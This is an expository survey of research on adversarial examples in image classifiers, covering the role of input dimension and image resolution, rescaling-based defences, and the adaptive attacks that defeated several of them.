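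An experiment by Shafahi and colleagues also suggests that the number of pixels is not the main cause of vulnerability. MNIST digits enlarged to 56 × 56 have 3,136 values, about as many as the 3,072 in CIFAR-10 images, and both datasets have ten classes. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were still far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute at least part of the gap to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 images, which spreads each class more widely through the cube of possible images.

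### When a robust classifier can exist

People recognise photographs despite small changes to the pixels, so at least one robust classifier of photographs exists. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) asked what this implies about the photographs. They rescaled images to fit in a ball of radius 1 and considered classifiers that fail on at most a share δ of images when an attacker can move each image by an L2 distance of up to ε.

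They proved that if such a classifier exists, at least one class must have a share 1 − δ or more of its images packed into a set with a volume of at most

C · e^(−nε)

where C is the volume of the region to which the classifier gives that label. An image is safe only if it lies more than ε inside the region for its label, and in many dimensions almost none of a region's volume is that deep. If someone shrinks the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions by 1%, the smaller ball has about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the original volume. The safe images have to fit into a remainder of this kind.

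Small volume isn't enough, because two classes could occupy the same tiny region. Pal and colleagues' second theorem adds a separation condition. Each class must have a set that contains at least 1 − δ of its images, and at most a share γ of its images may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. There is then a classifier that an attacker can make fail on at most δ + γ of images. It labels everything within ε of a class's set as that class, and these zones don't overlap if the sets are more than 2ε apart.

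One of their examples shows that a classifier can resist small changes to most images even in high dimensions. The images lie on the surface of a sphere of radius 1. The first class surrounds one point, with its images spread evenly over distances from 0 to 0.1, and the second class covers the rest of the sphere evenly. A flat cut at distance 0.1 separates them. An attacker who can move an image by 0.01 succeeds on only the outer tenth of the first class and, in high dimensions, on almost none of the second. Shafahi and colleagues' bound doesn't apply because the first class's density is unbounded at the central point.

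The theorems are about what is possible and don't provide a way to train a robust classifier. Some trivial classifiers are robust even when the classes aren't tightly packed. If 95% of pictures show dogs, a classifier that always answers "dog" is right 95% of the time, and no attacker can change its answer. For photographs, researchers can estimate how small the classes are, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider it generally intractable to check whether the classes are separated as the second theorem requires.

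### Attackers who control part of the input

An attacker may control only some of the values a model receives, such as the pixels under a sticker or the output of one of several sensors. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, measured how much this limits PGD. For each image, they let the attack change only a random subset of the values, or move only along a random set of directions.

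Success depended almost entirely on ε · s for L∞ attacks and on ε · √s for L2 attacks, where ε is the attack's budget and s is the share of dimensions the attacker controls. An attacker who controls a random tenth of the dimensions therefore needs about 10 times the L∞ budget, or 3.2 times the L2 budget, to succeed as often as one who controls them all. The pattern held for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It also matches Fawzi and colleagues' finding that restricting an attacker to 1% of the dimensions makes the smallest successful L2 change about 10 times larger.

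All of this follows from the linear argument. An attacker who controls a random share s of the values controls about the same share of the L1 norm of the weights, so the score moves by ε · s · ‖w‖₁. Shafahi and colleagues' bound for L2 and L∞ attacks does not depend on dimension in this way. Godfrey and colleagues do not call this a contradiction, because a lower bound need not change with the actual success rate. Still, the result favours an explanation based on how networks respond to their inputs over one based only on the geometry of the cube.

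On ImageNet, success fell markedly only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the dimensions. Adding protected inputs until the attacker controls half of the total would therefore give little protection by this measure. The dimensions were also chosen at random, and an attacker who can choose which values to change should do better. Query attacks often need very few dimensions. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2023), in *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, note that an attack that succeeds after a few queries has in effect searched only a small subspace, and they derive sufficient conditions for such attacks to exist.

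### How much of image space a network gives to each class

Pal and colleagues' theorems suggest that a robust classifier should give each label only to inputs in or near the small region where that class's images lie. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) measured how far ordinary networks are from doing this. For each class, they studied the set of inputs that a network gives that label with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the confidence passed 90%.

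They then estimated how many directions the samples spread out in. One of their measures, the participation ratio, uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their principal directions:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The ratio is 20 if the samples vary equally in 20 directions and in no others, and close to 1 if one direction has nearly all the variance.

| Model | Values in the input | Participation ratio of the model's set | Participation ratio of real images |
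|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Ordinary ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

CLIP has no fixed classes, so Salvatore and colleagues measured the set of images that match a given text far more closely than real photographs usually do. The set for a string of random letters was about as large as the set for "a photo of a bedroom", and the samples from both looked like noise.

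A set that extends in nearly every direction should pass close to any given image. Salvatore and colleagues used a simple model in which the set is an ellipsoid in 3,072 dimensions. When the ellipsoid extends in only a few directions, its average squared distance from a random image is about 500, almost the same as between two random images. When it extends in all of them, the average falls to about 50. That is still an L2 distance of about 7, four times the size of an 8/255 attack on a CIFAR-10 image, so the model explains only part of the vulnerability of real networks.

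Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets. Even the most robust network's sets had a participation ratio of about 250, far above that of real images. In one network with 71% robust accuracy, a person could recognise samples from the classes with the lowest ratios as a horse, a dog or a deer.

Salvatore and colleagues treat the high dimension as the basic cause of adversarial examples, but their sampling method makes that hard to establish. Each sample starts as random noise, which already varies in every direction, and the search stops as soon as the network is confident. If a small change is enough, the sample is still almost pure noise and the participation ratio is close to its maximum. The ratio therefore partly measures how easily an attacker can fool the network, so it would correlate somewhat with robust accuracy even if high dimension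 were not the cause.

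## Measured robustness at different image resolutions

When researchers train a separate network for each image size, the networks for higher-resolution images can usually be fooled by a smaller change to each pixel, although the total change, measured by the L2 norm, often has to be larger. A network that already resists attacks can gain one or two percentage points of robust accuracy when tested on slightly higher-resolution images, largely because it makes fewer mistakes on unaltered images. Larger models and more training data have raised robust accuracy by much more.

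### A separate network for each size

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank large images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. Every size shows the same scene, and the larger versions have real extra detail rather than copied pixels. Over this range the input dimension n grows 39-fold, from 12,288 to 480,000. They used three sets of images:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed.
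- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 AI-generated images, and the task is to tell which of ten image generators made each one.

The experiments used four network designs: MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet-50, and a small classifier on top of CLIP's image encoder. Each design had four versions: one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training, one that compressed its images as JPEGs, and one that removed noise from them. Across four image sizes and three datasets, this made 192 networks, each trained and tested at a single size.

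The experimenters used PGD with practically no limit on the size of the perturbation. The attack took small steps until the label changed, for up to 5,000 steps, and they recorded the mean squared error (MSE) at that point. A network's score is the MSE that is enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly, so a higher score means a more robust network. The table gives the score of the most robust network at each image size, in millionths, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1.

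| Dataset | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 | Fall from 64 to 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-30 | 316 | 149 | 87 | 57 | 6-fold |
| VegSeed | 667 | 100 | 74 | 43 | 15-fold |
| ResynthDB | 71 | 38 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 22-fold |

The Food-30 row shows the same design at every image size, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, but on the other two datasets the most robust design changed with image size. On ResynthDB, the fall is even larger for a single design, at 23-fold for the adversarially trained EfficientNet and about 340-fold for the adversarially trained MobileNet. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the effect is stronger when a classifier has to rely on weak cues, as it does when telling one image generator from another.

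On Food-30, the robustness score fell with every increase in image size for all 16 combinations of model design and defence. But resolution mattered less on that dataset than training did. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 at 400 × 400 tolerated about four times the MSE that the ordinarily trained one did at 64 × 64.

The results for CLIP suggest that the number of inputs to the network is not the whole explanation. CLIP's encoder, whose weights were frozen, takes only 224 × 224 images, so the experimenters resized every picture to that size. The undefended CLIP classifier's score on Food-30 still fell 6.5-fold between the 64-pixel and 400-pixel versions. The encoder had 150,528 inputs in both cases, so something else, such as the finer detail in the images, must have caused the fall.

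### The same result in other units

Whether these networks became less robust depends on the norm used to measure the perturbation. The table converts the Food-30 row. The typical change is the root-mean-square change per pixel value (the square root of the MSE).

| Image | n | MSE | Typical change per value | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 0.000316 | 4.5/255 | 2.0 |
| 128 × 128 | 49,152 | 0.000149 | 3.1/255 | 2.7 |
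| 256 × 256 | 196,608 | 0.0000865 | 2.4/255 | 4.1 |
| 400 × 400 | 480,000 | 0.0000568 | 1.9/255 | 5.2 |

At 400 × 400 an attacker needs less than half the change per value, but an L2 change 2.6 times as large.

For the trained ResNet-50, the change per value shrinks 2.4-fold and the L2 norm grows 2.6-fold, which is almost exactly halfway between the two extremes from the previous section. For a classifier that averages neighbouring pixels, the L2 norm would grow 6.25-fold, and for a network with random weights, the change per value would shrink 6.25-fold.

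By the same conversion, L2 for the best networks on the other datasets rises from 2.9 to 4.6 on VegSeed and from 0.9 to 1.3 on ResynthDB. Adversarial examples for the best networks therefore become easier to make at higher resolution by MSE but harder by L2. They become easier by both measures only if the MSE falls more than 39-fold, the factor by which n grows. This never happened on Food-30, but on ResynthDB it happened to MobileNet and ResNet-50, with and without adversarial training.

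MSE is probably the better guide to what a person would notice, since it doesn't grow just because a picture has more pixels. But some of the measured changes are smaller than 1/255, which is one step in an ordinary image file. The typical change is about 0.5/255 for the best ResynthDB network at 400 × 400 and 0.3/255 for the undefended ResNet-50 on Food-30. A real attacker would have to change fewer values by a full step each, which would be less efficient.

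### Classes take up less of the space

Pal and colleagues had proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class packs nearly all its images into a tiny volume. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues checked whether real classes do this and whether resolution makes a difference. They drew a box around the images of each class, with its sides along the directions in which those images vary most independently (their principal components), and computed

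λ = −ln(volume of the box) / n

The volume is then e^(−λn), and e^(−λ) is the geometric mean of the side lengths. For comparison, the cube of all possible images has sides of length 1.

| Dataset | λ at 32 × 32 | Average side | λ at 96 × 96 | Average side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 0.45 | 2.91 | 0.05 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 0.44 | 2.27 | 0.10 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 0.28 | 2.70 | 0.07 |

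For an average VegSeed class, the box fills about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷ of the cube at 32 × 32 and about 10⁻³⁴⁹⁴¹ at 96 × 96. A likely reason is that neighbouring pixels in a sharp photograph are nearly equal. Extra pixels mostly add directions in which neighbours differ, and real photographs hardly vary in those directions.

The figures are rough. A box in n dimensions has no volume unless it contains more than n images, and n is 27,648 at 96 × 96. To get at least 30,000 images per class, the experimenters flipped, rotated, cropped, filtered and compressed the originals. For VegSeed, this meant making about 100 versions of each of 300 photographs. At 96 × 96 the number of images is only slightly larger than n, which tends to make some sides of the box too short, so the estimates probably overstate how fast the classes shrink.

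Even with that allowance, networks trained on sharper images failed after smaller changes per pixel, although sharper images meet Pal and colleagues' condition more easily. This makes high-dimensional geometry alone a less likely cause of the vulnerability, and the networks or their training a more likely one. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave the cause open, and the classes may still fail Pal and colleagues' separation condition.

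### The extra cost of choosing the label

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues proved that a targeted attack needs only a limited amount more change than an untargeted one if images are spread widely over the cube and every label covers at least a share V₀ of it. A guarantee that attacks of L2 size ε reach some other label then becomes a guarantee that attacks of size

ε + √(ln(1/V₀) / π)

reach any chosen label. For 30 labels of equal size the second term is about 1.04, whatever the resolution. Measured by MSE, a fixed extra distance counts for less and less as n grows.

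The volume estimates confirm that real images do not meet the first assumption, so the experiments matter more. The table compares the MSE needed for 90% success in targeted and untargeted attacks.

| Dataset | Average target, 64 × 64 | Average target, 400 × 400 | Hardest target, 64 × 64 | Hardest target, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 3.8 times | 2.3 times | 6.3 times | 3.2 times |
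| Food-30 | 3.6 times | 2.6 times | 5.5 times | 4.4 times |
| ResynthDB | 3.5 times | 3.9 times | 6.5 times | 6.5 times |

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call the extra change needed for a targeted attack modest. It is not negligible in relative terms, but it is no real obstacle. Taking square roots gives an L2 change 1.5 to 2 times as large on average, and about 2.5 times as large for the hardest label. No pairing of true class and target label made the attack practically impossible.

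The relative cost fell with resolution on two of the datasets, as the theorem suggests, but not on ResynthDB. The L2 gap also changed with resolution, growing on Food-30 from about 1.7 at 64 × 64 to 3.2 at 400 × 400.

### One network at several sizes

A defender can also give a trained network higher-resolution images without retraining it. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) adversarially trained eight networks on 224 × 224 images with an L∞ budget of 4/255, then tested them on images from 192 to 384 pixels a side. Every network had its highest robust accuracy at 256 or 288 pixels, 0.2 to 2.2 percentage points higher than at 224.

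Ordinary ImageNet models often classify better at a resolution somewhat above the one they trained on. A likely reason is that training enlarges random crops of each photograph, so objects look bigger in training than in testing, and a higher test resolution makes up the difference. Higher resolution also gives the attacker more values to change with the same budget for each, which was a reason to expect robustness to fall instead.

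The results for their largest convolutional network make it possible to separate the two effects. The attack success rates below follow from the clean and robust accuracies.

| Test image | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 4/255 | Attack success, 4/255 | Robust accuracy, 8/255 | Attack success, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192 × 192 | 74.1% | 53.0% | 28.5% | 29.5% | 60.2% |
| 224 × 224 | 75.9% | 56.1% | 26.1% | 30.4% | 59.9% |
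| 256 × 256 | 76.9% | 57.3% | 25.5% | 31.0% | 59.7% |
| 288 × 288 | 77.7% | 57.2% | 26.4% | 29.8% | 61.6% |
| 320 × 320 | 77.2% | 56.6% | 26.7% | 27.9% | 63.9% |

Raising the resolution from 224 to 256 pixels increased robust accuracy by 1.2 points at a perturbation budget of 4/255, the budget used in training. About 0.7 of those points come from higher clean accuracy, because the network classified more clean images correctly and attacks flipped nearly the same share of them. Beyond 256 pixels, attacks succeeded more often. At 8/255, the network was clearly less robust at 320 pixels than at 224, even though its clean accuracy was higher.

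Singh and colleagues also tested L2 attacks, raising the L2 budget in proportion to image width to keep the allowance per pixel constant. The gains from higher resolution were then marginal.

### Whether the two studies conflict

The headline results sound opposed, but the experiments differ in four ways that matter:

- **Range.** Moving from 224 to 256 pixels adds 31% more values. Moving from 64 to 400 multiplies them by 39.
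- **What counts as success.** Robust accuracy gives credit for better recognition of clean images. The 90% score leaves out every image that the network got wrong before the attack.
- **What changes.** Singh and colleagues kept the network's weights and changed only the test images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained a new network for each size.
- **Adversarial training.** Singh and colleagues trained against attacks with a fixed budget per pixel value. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues stopped each training attack as soon as the label changed, so their networks never had to withstand any particular change per pixel.

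Where the studies overlap, their results agree reasonably well. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues note that networks for larger images usually had higher clean accuracy and could keep a higher overall accuracy against very small perturbations. They lost that advantage under larger perturbations. Singh and colleagues' network behaved similarly, and its best test size fell from 288 pixels at a budget of 2/255 to 256 pixels at 8/255.

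Because of the difference in adversarial training, it is unclear whether networks trained at each size against the same budget per pixel would lose any robustness. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues came closer to testing this with adversarially trained networks, which did benefit from full-size photographs, but they used only tiny perturbations.

*On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Pan and Zufelt, 2020) also found that an intermediate image size can be the most robust. Pan and Zufelt trained networks on five datasets, each at three image sizes, and attacked them with four white-box methods at L∞ budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. On handwritten digits and small pictures of clothes, the smallest images, 14 × 14, were almost always the most robust. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the original 32 × 32 images did best. Shrinking those images to 16 × 16 removed detail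 that the network needed to distinguish similar classes, and enlarging them to 64 × 64 gave the attacker more pixels without adding any detail.

On ImageNet, the undefended networks' accuracy under attack was at most 3.1% at every image size, too low for a useful comparison between sizes. Pan and Zufelt then smoothed or JPEG-compressed the attacked images before classifying them. With these defences, larger images did better at small perturbation budgets because compression destroyed less of what the network needed, but their accuracy usually fell faster as the budget grew. At 8/255 and above, 224 × 224 ImageNet images did very poorly with JPEG compression. These gains are weak evidence of robustness because Pan and Zufelt describe no attack designed to survive the compression.

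### The attacker's grid

In most of these experiments, the attacker's freedom and the detail in the image increase together. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) changes only the attacker's freedom. It attacks a detector of images that belong to none of a network's known classes. The detector uses a large vision transformer that takes 384 × 384 images, and it measures how far an image's internal features are from those of the nearest known class. The images from known classes came from CIFAR-100 and the others from CIFAR-10, all 32 × 32 pictures enlarged to fit.

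Two versions of the attack used the same network, images and L∞ budget of 1/255. In one, the attacker altered the outsider images after they had been enlarged and could set 442,368 values separately. In the other, the attacker altered the 32 × 32 originals, which have only 3,072 values. The scores below are the probability that the detector rates a random outsider as more foreign than a random known image, so guessing would score 50%.

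| Detector | No attack | Attack on the 32 × 32 grid | Attack on the 384 × 384 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard distance | 98.0% | 93.1% | 41.3% |
| Distance relative to the dataset as a whole | 97.1% | 90.1% | 71.8% |

The attack predictably did more damage with the fine grid, because an attacker can use it to copy anything that works on the coarse one. The gap was large, with the standard detector losing about 5 points under the coarse grid and doing worse than guessing under the fine one.

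This result concerns a detector of unfamiliar images rather than a classifier, and the attack was simple, so the coarse grid may protect less against a stronger attack. However, the experiment isolates a disadvantage of higher resolution that the other studies measure together with its benefits. Enlarging small pictures for a network adds no detail, and a system that also accepts pictures that are already large lets attackers use the finer grid.

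### Whether attacks become easier to detect

More pixels may also give a defender more evidence of tampering. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, trained a simple detector on spatial frequencies, meaning how much of an image consists of coarse patterns and how much of fine ones. They attacked ordinarily trained networks on shrunken ImageNet photographs with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Working from the image alone, the detector missed 11% of the images altered by AutoAttack at 32 × 32 and 4% at 64 × 64. Results for PGD were similar, and detection improved further at 128 × 128.

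The trend did not extend to attacks that search for the smallest change that works. DeepFool, which repeatedly steps towards the nearest decision boundary, escaped detection about half the time at both image sizes, and the detector performed little better than chance. An attacker facing such a detector could switch methods. Lorenz and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks.

### Compared with larger models and more data

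A defender who has enough computing time to use higher-resolution images could use it for a larger network instead. The larger network was the better choice in Singh and colleagues' experiments. The table lists their results beside those of Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, all on ImageNet at 4/255.

| Change | Robust accuracy before | Robust accuracy after |
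|---|---|---|
| Test images of 256 pixels instead of 224 (Singh and colleagues) | 56.1% | 57.3% |
| Network with 89 million parameters instead of 29 million (Singh and colleagues) | 49.5% | 56.1% |
| Better starting weights, more varied training images and longer training (Singh and colleagues) | 37.6% | 49.5% |
| A billion parameters and over a billion training images, against the previous record (Wang and colleagues) | 59.6% | 71.0% |

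The comparison somewhat favours the alternatives, because they require retraining and testing at 256 pixels does not. The last row also combines several changes. Still, no result at a higher resolution comes close to an 11-point gain.

To save compute for larger-scale training, Wang and colleagues by default do most of their adversarial training on 112 × 112 images with one-step attacks, then finish with a short period at 224 × 224 with three-step attacks. In a trial with a smaller transformer, doing the long first stage at 112 pixels instead of 224 cut that stage's compute to a quarter, while robust accuracy against 20 steps of PGD fell only from 54.5% to 52.5%. Leaving out the final stage at full size reduced robust accuracy to 39.3%.

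Every entry on RobustBench's CIFAR leaderboards starts from 32 × 32 images, so the leaderboards show the effect of scale but not of resolution. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, one training method with 50 million synthetic images gives 38.8% robust accuracy with a smaller network and 42.7% with a larger one. Entries using that larger network have reached 30.0% with no extra images, 34.6% with a million synthetic images and 42.7% with 50 million, though their training methods also differed. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with 300 million extra synthetic images now ranks first, at 73.7%. The entry that scored 75.28% under the standard attacks ranks second because an attack adapted to its defence reduced its accuracy to 73.1%.

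Increasing model size and training data also helps against image changes that are not bounded by a norm. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on images with shifted colours, overlaid shapes, pasted objects, common damage such as blur, and artistic renderings of the same objects. None of these attacks used gradients. Attack success fell by 13.4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters and by 3.2 points for each tenfold increase in training images.

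Larger models usually have more training data as well, so those two figures partly overlap. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, model size accounted for 12.5 points per tenfold increase and the number of images for only 0.5. The quality of the data seemed to matter more than the quantity. The most robust model, at 10.3% attack success, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images, while models trained on 22 billion images were slightly less robust. Several of the 36 models take 384-pixel images instead of 224-pixel ones, but Zimmerli and colleagues did not estimate the effect of resolution separately.

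## Defences that rescale images, and attacks on the rescaling step

A defender can also resize each image just before classification, without changing the classifier. Adversarial perturbations depend on exact pixel values, so resizing might ruin the perturbation and leave the object recognisable. Several defences of this kind had high reported accuracy under attack, but lost most or all of it once attackers accounted for the resizing. Resizing can also help the attacker, because most systems shrink large images to fit the model, often by a method that ignores most of the pixels. The attacker can then put all the changes in the few pixels the method uses.

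### Cleaning the image and enlarging it

A super-resolution network enlarges an image and fills in plausible detail learned from photographs. In *Image Super-Resolution as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019) passed images through one before giving them to an ordinary classifier. They argued that an attacked image lies slightly outside the set of natural-looking images, and that a network trained to produce such images should move it back into that set.

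The defence first removes noise. It converts the image into wavelet coefficients, each of which measures how strongly a pattern of a certain size appears at a certain place. Photographs have a few large coefficients and many near zero, whereas a faint perturbation adds mostly small ones. The defence therefore moves every coefficient towards zero by a threshold, stopping at zero. With a threshold of 5, a coefficient of 12 becomes 7 and one of −3 becomes 0. The super-resolution network then doubles the width and height of the cleaned image, and the classifier labels the result.

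The table shows the share of 5,000 ImageNet photographs that the classifier Inception v3 labelled correctly. Before any attack, it had labelled all of them correctly.

| Attack | No defence | With denoising and super-resolution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 97.0% |
| One gradient step, budget 10/255 | 30.5% | 79.7% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 0.8% | 96.0% |
| Many steps with momentum | 1.7% | 95.9% |
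| Many steps with momentum and random resizing | 0.6% | 31.7% |

Mustafa and colleagues built all these attacked images against the undefended classifier, so the attacker knew nothing about the defence. The attack in the last row randomly resizes and pads the image while building the perturbation, which forces the perturbation to work at many sizes. Its inventors wanted perturbations that transfer between models and did not have this defence in mind. Even so, accuracy was 64 points lower than in the row above.

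An attacker who knew about the defence could probably do even better. Mustafa and colleagues considered the defence hard to attack directly because the pipeline as a whole is not differentiable. But the super-resolution network has ordinary gradients, and Athalye and colleagues had already shown how to get past non-differentiable steps with a smooth approximation.

### Choosing pixels at random

*RAIN* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2020) makes the resizing unpredictable. It divides the image into 2 × 2 blocks and keeps one randomly chosen pixel from each, which halves the width and height. A 224 × 224 image has 12,544 blocks, so there are about 10⁷⁵⁵² ways to choose the pixels. The method then shifts the smaller image by a few pixels in a random direction, and pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the opposite edge. Finally, a super-resolution network enlarges the image to its original size.

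The super-resolution step is meant to protect accuracy on unperturbed images. On STL10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, randomly shrinking images and then enlarging them with ordinary bicubic interpolation preserved 81.2% of the classifier's correct answers. Enlarging them with a super-resolution network instead preserved 93.5%, because the network restored fine detail that the classifier relied on.

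The full method was tested on ImageNet photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly. With the defence, the classifier still labelled 93.3% of them correctly when there was no attack, 86.7% under DeepFool and 52.3% under Carlini and Wagner's attack, but only 1.2% under PGD. Without the defence, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack each reduced accuracy to zero.

Randomness interferes with an attack because the attacker computes a gradient for one random version of the image and the classifier then labels another. The remedy is to average the gradient over many random versions, a technique known as expectation over transformation. If T is the random resizing and C the classifier's output, then

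∇ₓ E[C(T(x))] = E[∇ₓ C(T(x))]

so the average of the gradients points in the direction that works best across all the versions. When Du and colleagues averaged over 40 versions, accuracy fell to 0% under PGD and 25.5% under Carlini and Wagner's attack.

Putting the random resizing in front of an adversarially trained classifier raised accuracy against the averaged PGD attack only from 36.1% to 36.3%, so adversarial training supplied practically all the resistance to PGD. But the resizing raised clean accuracy from 62.3% to 65.6%, and accuracy against Carlini and Wagner's attack from 34.9% to 47.3%.

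### Moving the places where pixels are read

Resampling an image means reading its colours at new positions, which may lie between the original pixels. Cao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *IRAD*, first tried the simplest version on CIFAR-10, moving every reading position by 1.5 pixels in each direction. With bilinear interpolation, robust accuracy against AutoAttack rose from 0% to 42.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.8% to 85.2%. With nearest-neighbour interpolation, robust accuracy was only 0.9%. The difference is probably due to blur, because bilinear interpolation halfway between pixels averages four neighbours, whereas nearest-neighbour interpolation copies a single pixel and so shifts the whole image, including the perturbation.

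Cao and colleagues' full method uses two networks. The first converts the image into a function that gives a colour for any position, including positions between pixels. The second computes a separate shift for each pixel, and the classifier receives the colours at the shifted positions. They trained both networks on pairs of clean and attacked images to turn the attacked version back into the clean one.

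The evaluation covered three kinds of attacker. The first attacked the classifier alone. The second knew about the defence but approximated it when computing gradients. The third ran AutoAttack on the defence and classifier together. The table gives CIFAR-10 results for this method, DISCO and DiffPure. DISCO repairs pixel colours without choosing new positions. DiffPure adds noise to the image, then removes it with an image generator.

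| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attacker ignores the defence | Attacker approximates the defence | Attacker uses the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRAD | 91.7% | 89.7% | 74.3% | 0% |
| DISCO | 89.3% | 85.6% | 22.6% | 0% |
| DiffPure | about 90% | 87.5% | 87.1% | 75.1% |

The learned resampling gave no protection against the third attacker. The 74.3% in the previous column also came from an attack that Cao and colleagues describe as adaptive, so an attacker who knows about a defence also needs an effective way to handle it.

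DiffPure was much more robust but took about 133 milliseconds per image, compared with less than one for IRAD. A shortened DiffPure followed by IRAD took 28 milliseconds and kept 74.1% robust accuracy. These robustness results may be too high, because DiffPure relies on random noise and AutoAttack can greatly overstate the robustness of a randomised defence, as it did for the next defence.

### Several resolutions and a vote between layers

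*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed the most ambitious of these defences, which seemed to match or beat the best adversarially trained networks without any adversarial training. The defence has three parts.

The first defence shrinks a 32 × 32 image to 16 × 16, 8 × 8 and 4 × 4, enlarges the copies to full size, and stacks them with the original, so each pixel has 12 numbers instead of three. Every copy also gets random noise, a random shift of up to three pixels, and small random changes of contrast and colour. The human eye inspired this design, as it constantly makes small movements and sees the same object at varying sharpness. An attacker has to mislead the network at all four resolutions at once, and fine patterns do not survive shrinking. For example, changes of +8, −8, −8 and +8 within a 2 × 2 block average out to zero in the 16 × 16 copy.

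The second part uses predictions from the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attached a small linear classifier to each layer of a ResNet152, a standard deep network. When they attacked the network's final answer, the classifiers on most of the earlier layers still gave the right label. An attack on the middle layers left the predictions from the early and late layers mostly unaffected.

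The third part, called CrossMax, combines the layers' predictions. An ordinary average is easy to manipulate, because one layer with an enormous score for the wrong class can outweigh all the others. In this made-up example, an attacker has captured layer C:

| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Layer B | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Layer C | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| Average | 3 | 2.7 | 7 |

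Averaging gives "fox". CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from that layer's scores, which gives (0, −2, −5), (0, −1, −3) and (−20, −18, 0). It then subtracts each class's highest score from that class's column. The dog column becomes −1, 0 and −17, and the other two do not change. Finally, it takes the median of each column, which is 0 for cat, −1 for dog and −3 for fox, so the answer is "cat". For the layers of a real network, the defence uses the third-highest value instead.

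Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the defence with the version of AutoAttack meant for randomised models, at a budget of 8/255.

| Version | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked resolutions only | 41.4% | 25.0% |
| With a CrossMax vote between layers | 53.1% | 46.3% |
| With a further vote between three such networks | 71.9% | 48.2% |
| Leading adversarially trained network at the time | 73.7% | 42.7% |

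Light adversarial training raised the best figures to 78.1% and 51.3%. Fort and Lakshminarayanan were also confident because, when they changed an image to raise a class's score, the result looked to a person like that class instead of noise. They proposed that a model is usually robust if attacks on it produce meaningful-looking images.

### The adaptive re-evaluation

In November 2024 Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr published a rebuttal, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, reporting that the defence's robust accuracy was near zero. Their attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and because of a bug, each round measured the perturbation limit of 8/255 from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. Fort (2025) reported in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that perturbations reached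 about 31/255 after four rounds and could in principle reach 160/255, which would be clearly visible.

The group that wrote the rebuttal accepted the correction and worked with a second group that had attacked the defence independently. In their corrected version, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024), they still found that the defence was far weaker than claimed.

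Two checks showed that the original test had been too weak. First, a plot of the loss around an image was full of spikes that would trap an attack following the gradient. The plot became smooth when the randomness was switched off. Second, Zhang and colleagues retrained the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, but the original attack found one only 60% of the time.

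They then strengthened the attack in stages, using 100 test images and the defence's published code. Each row below the plain PGD attack adds one improvement.

| Attack | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Built against a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
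| Gradients averaged over the random changes | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

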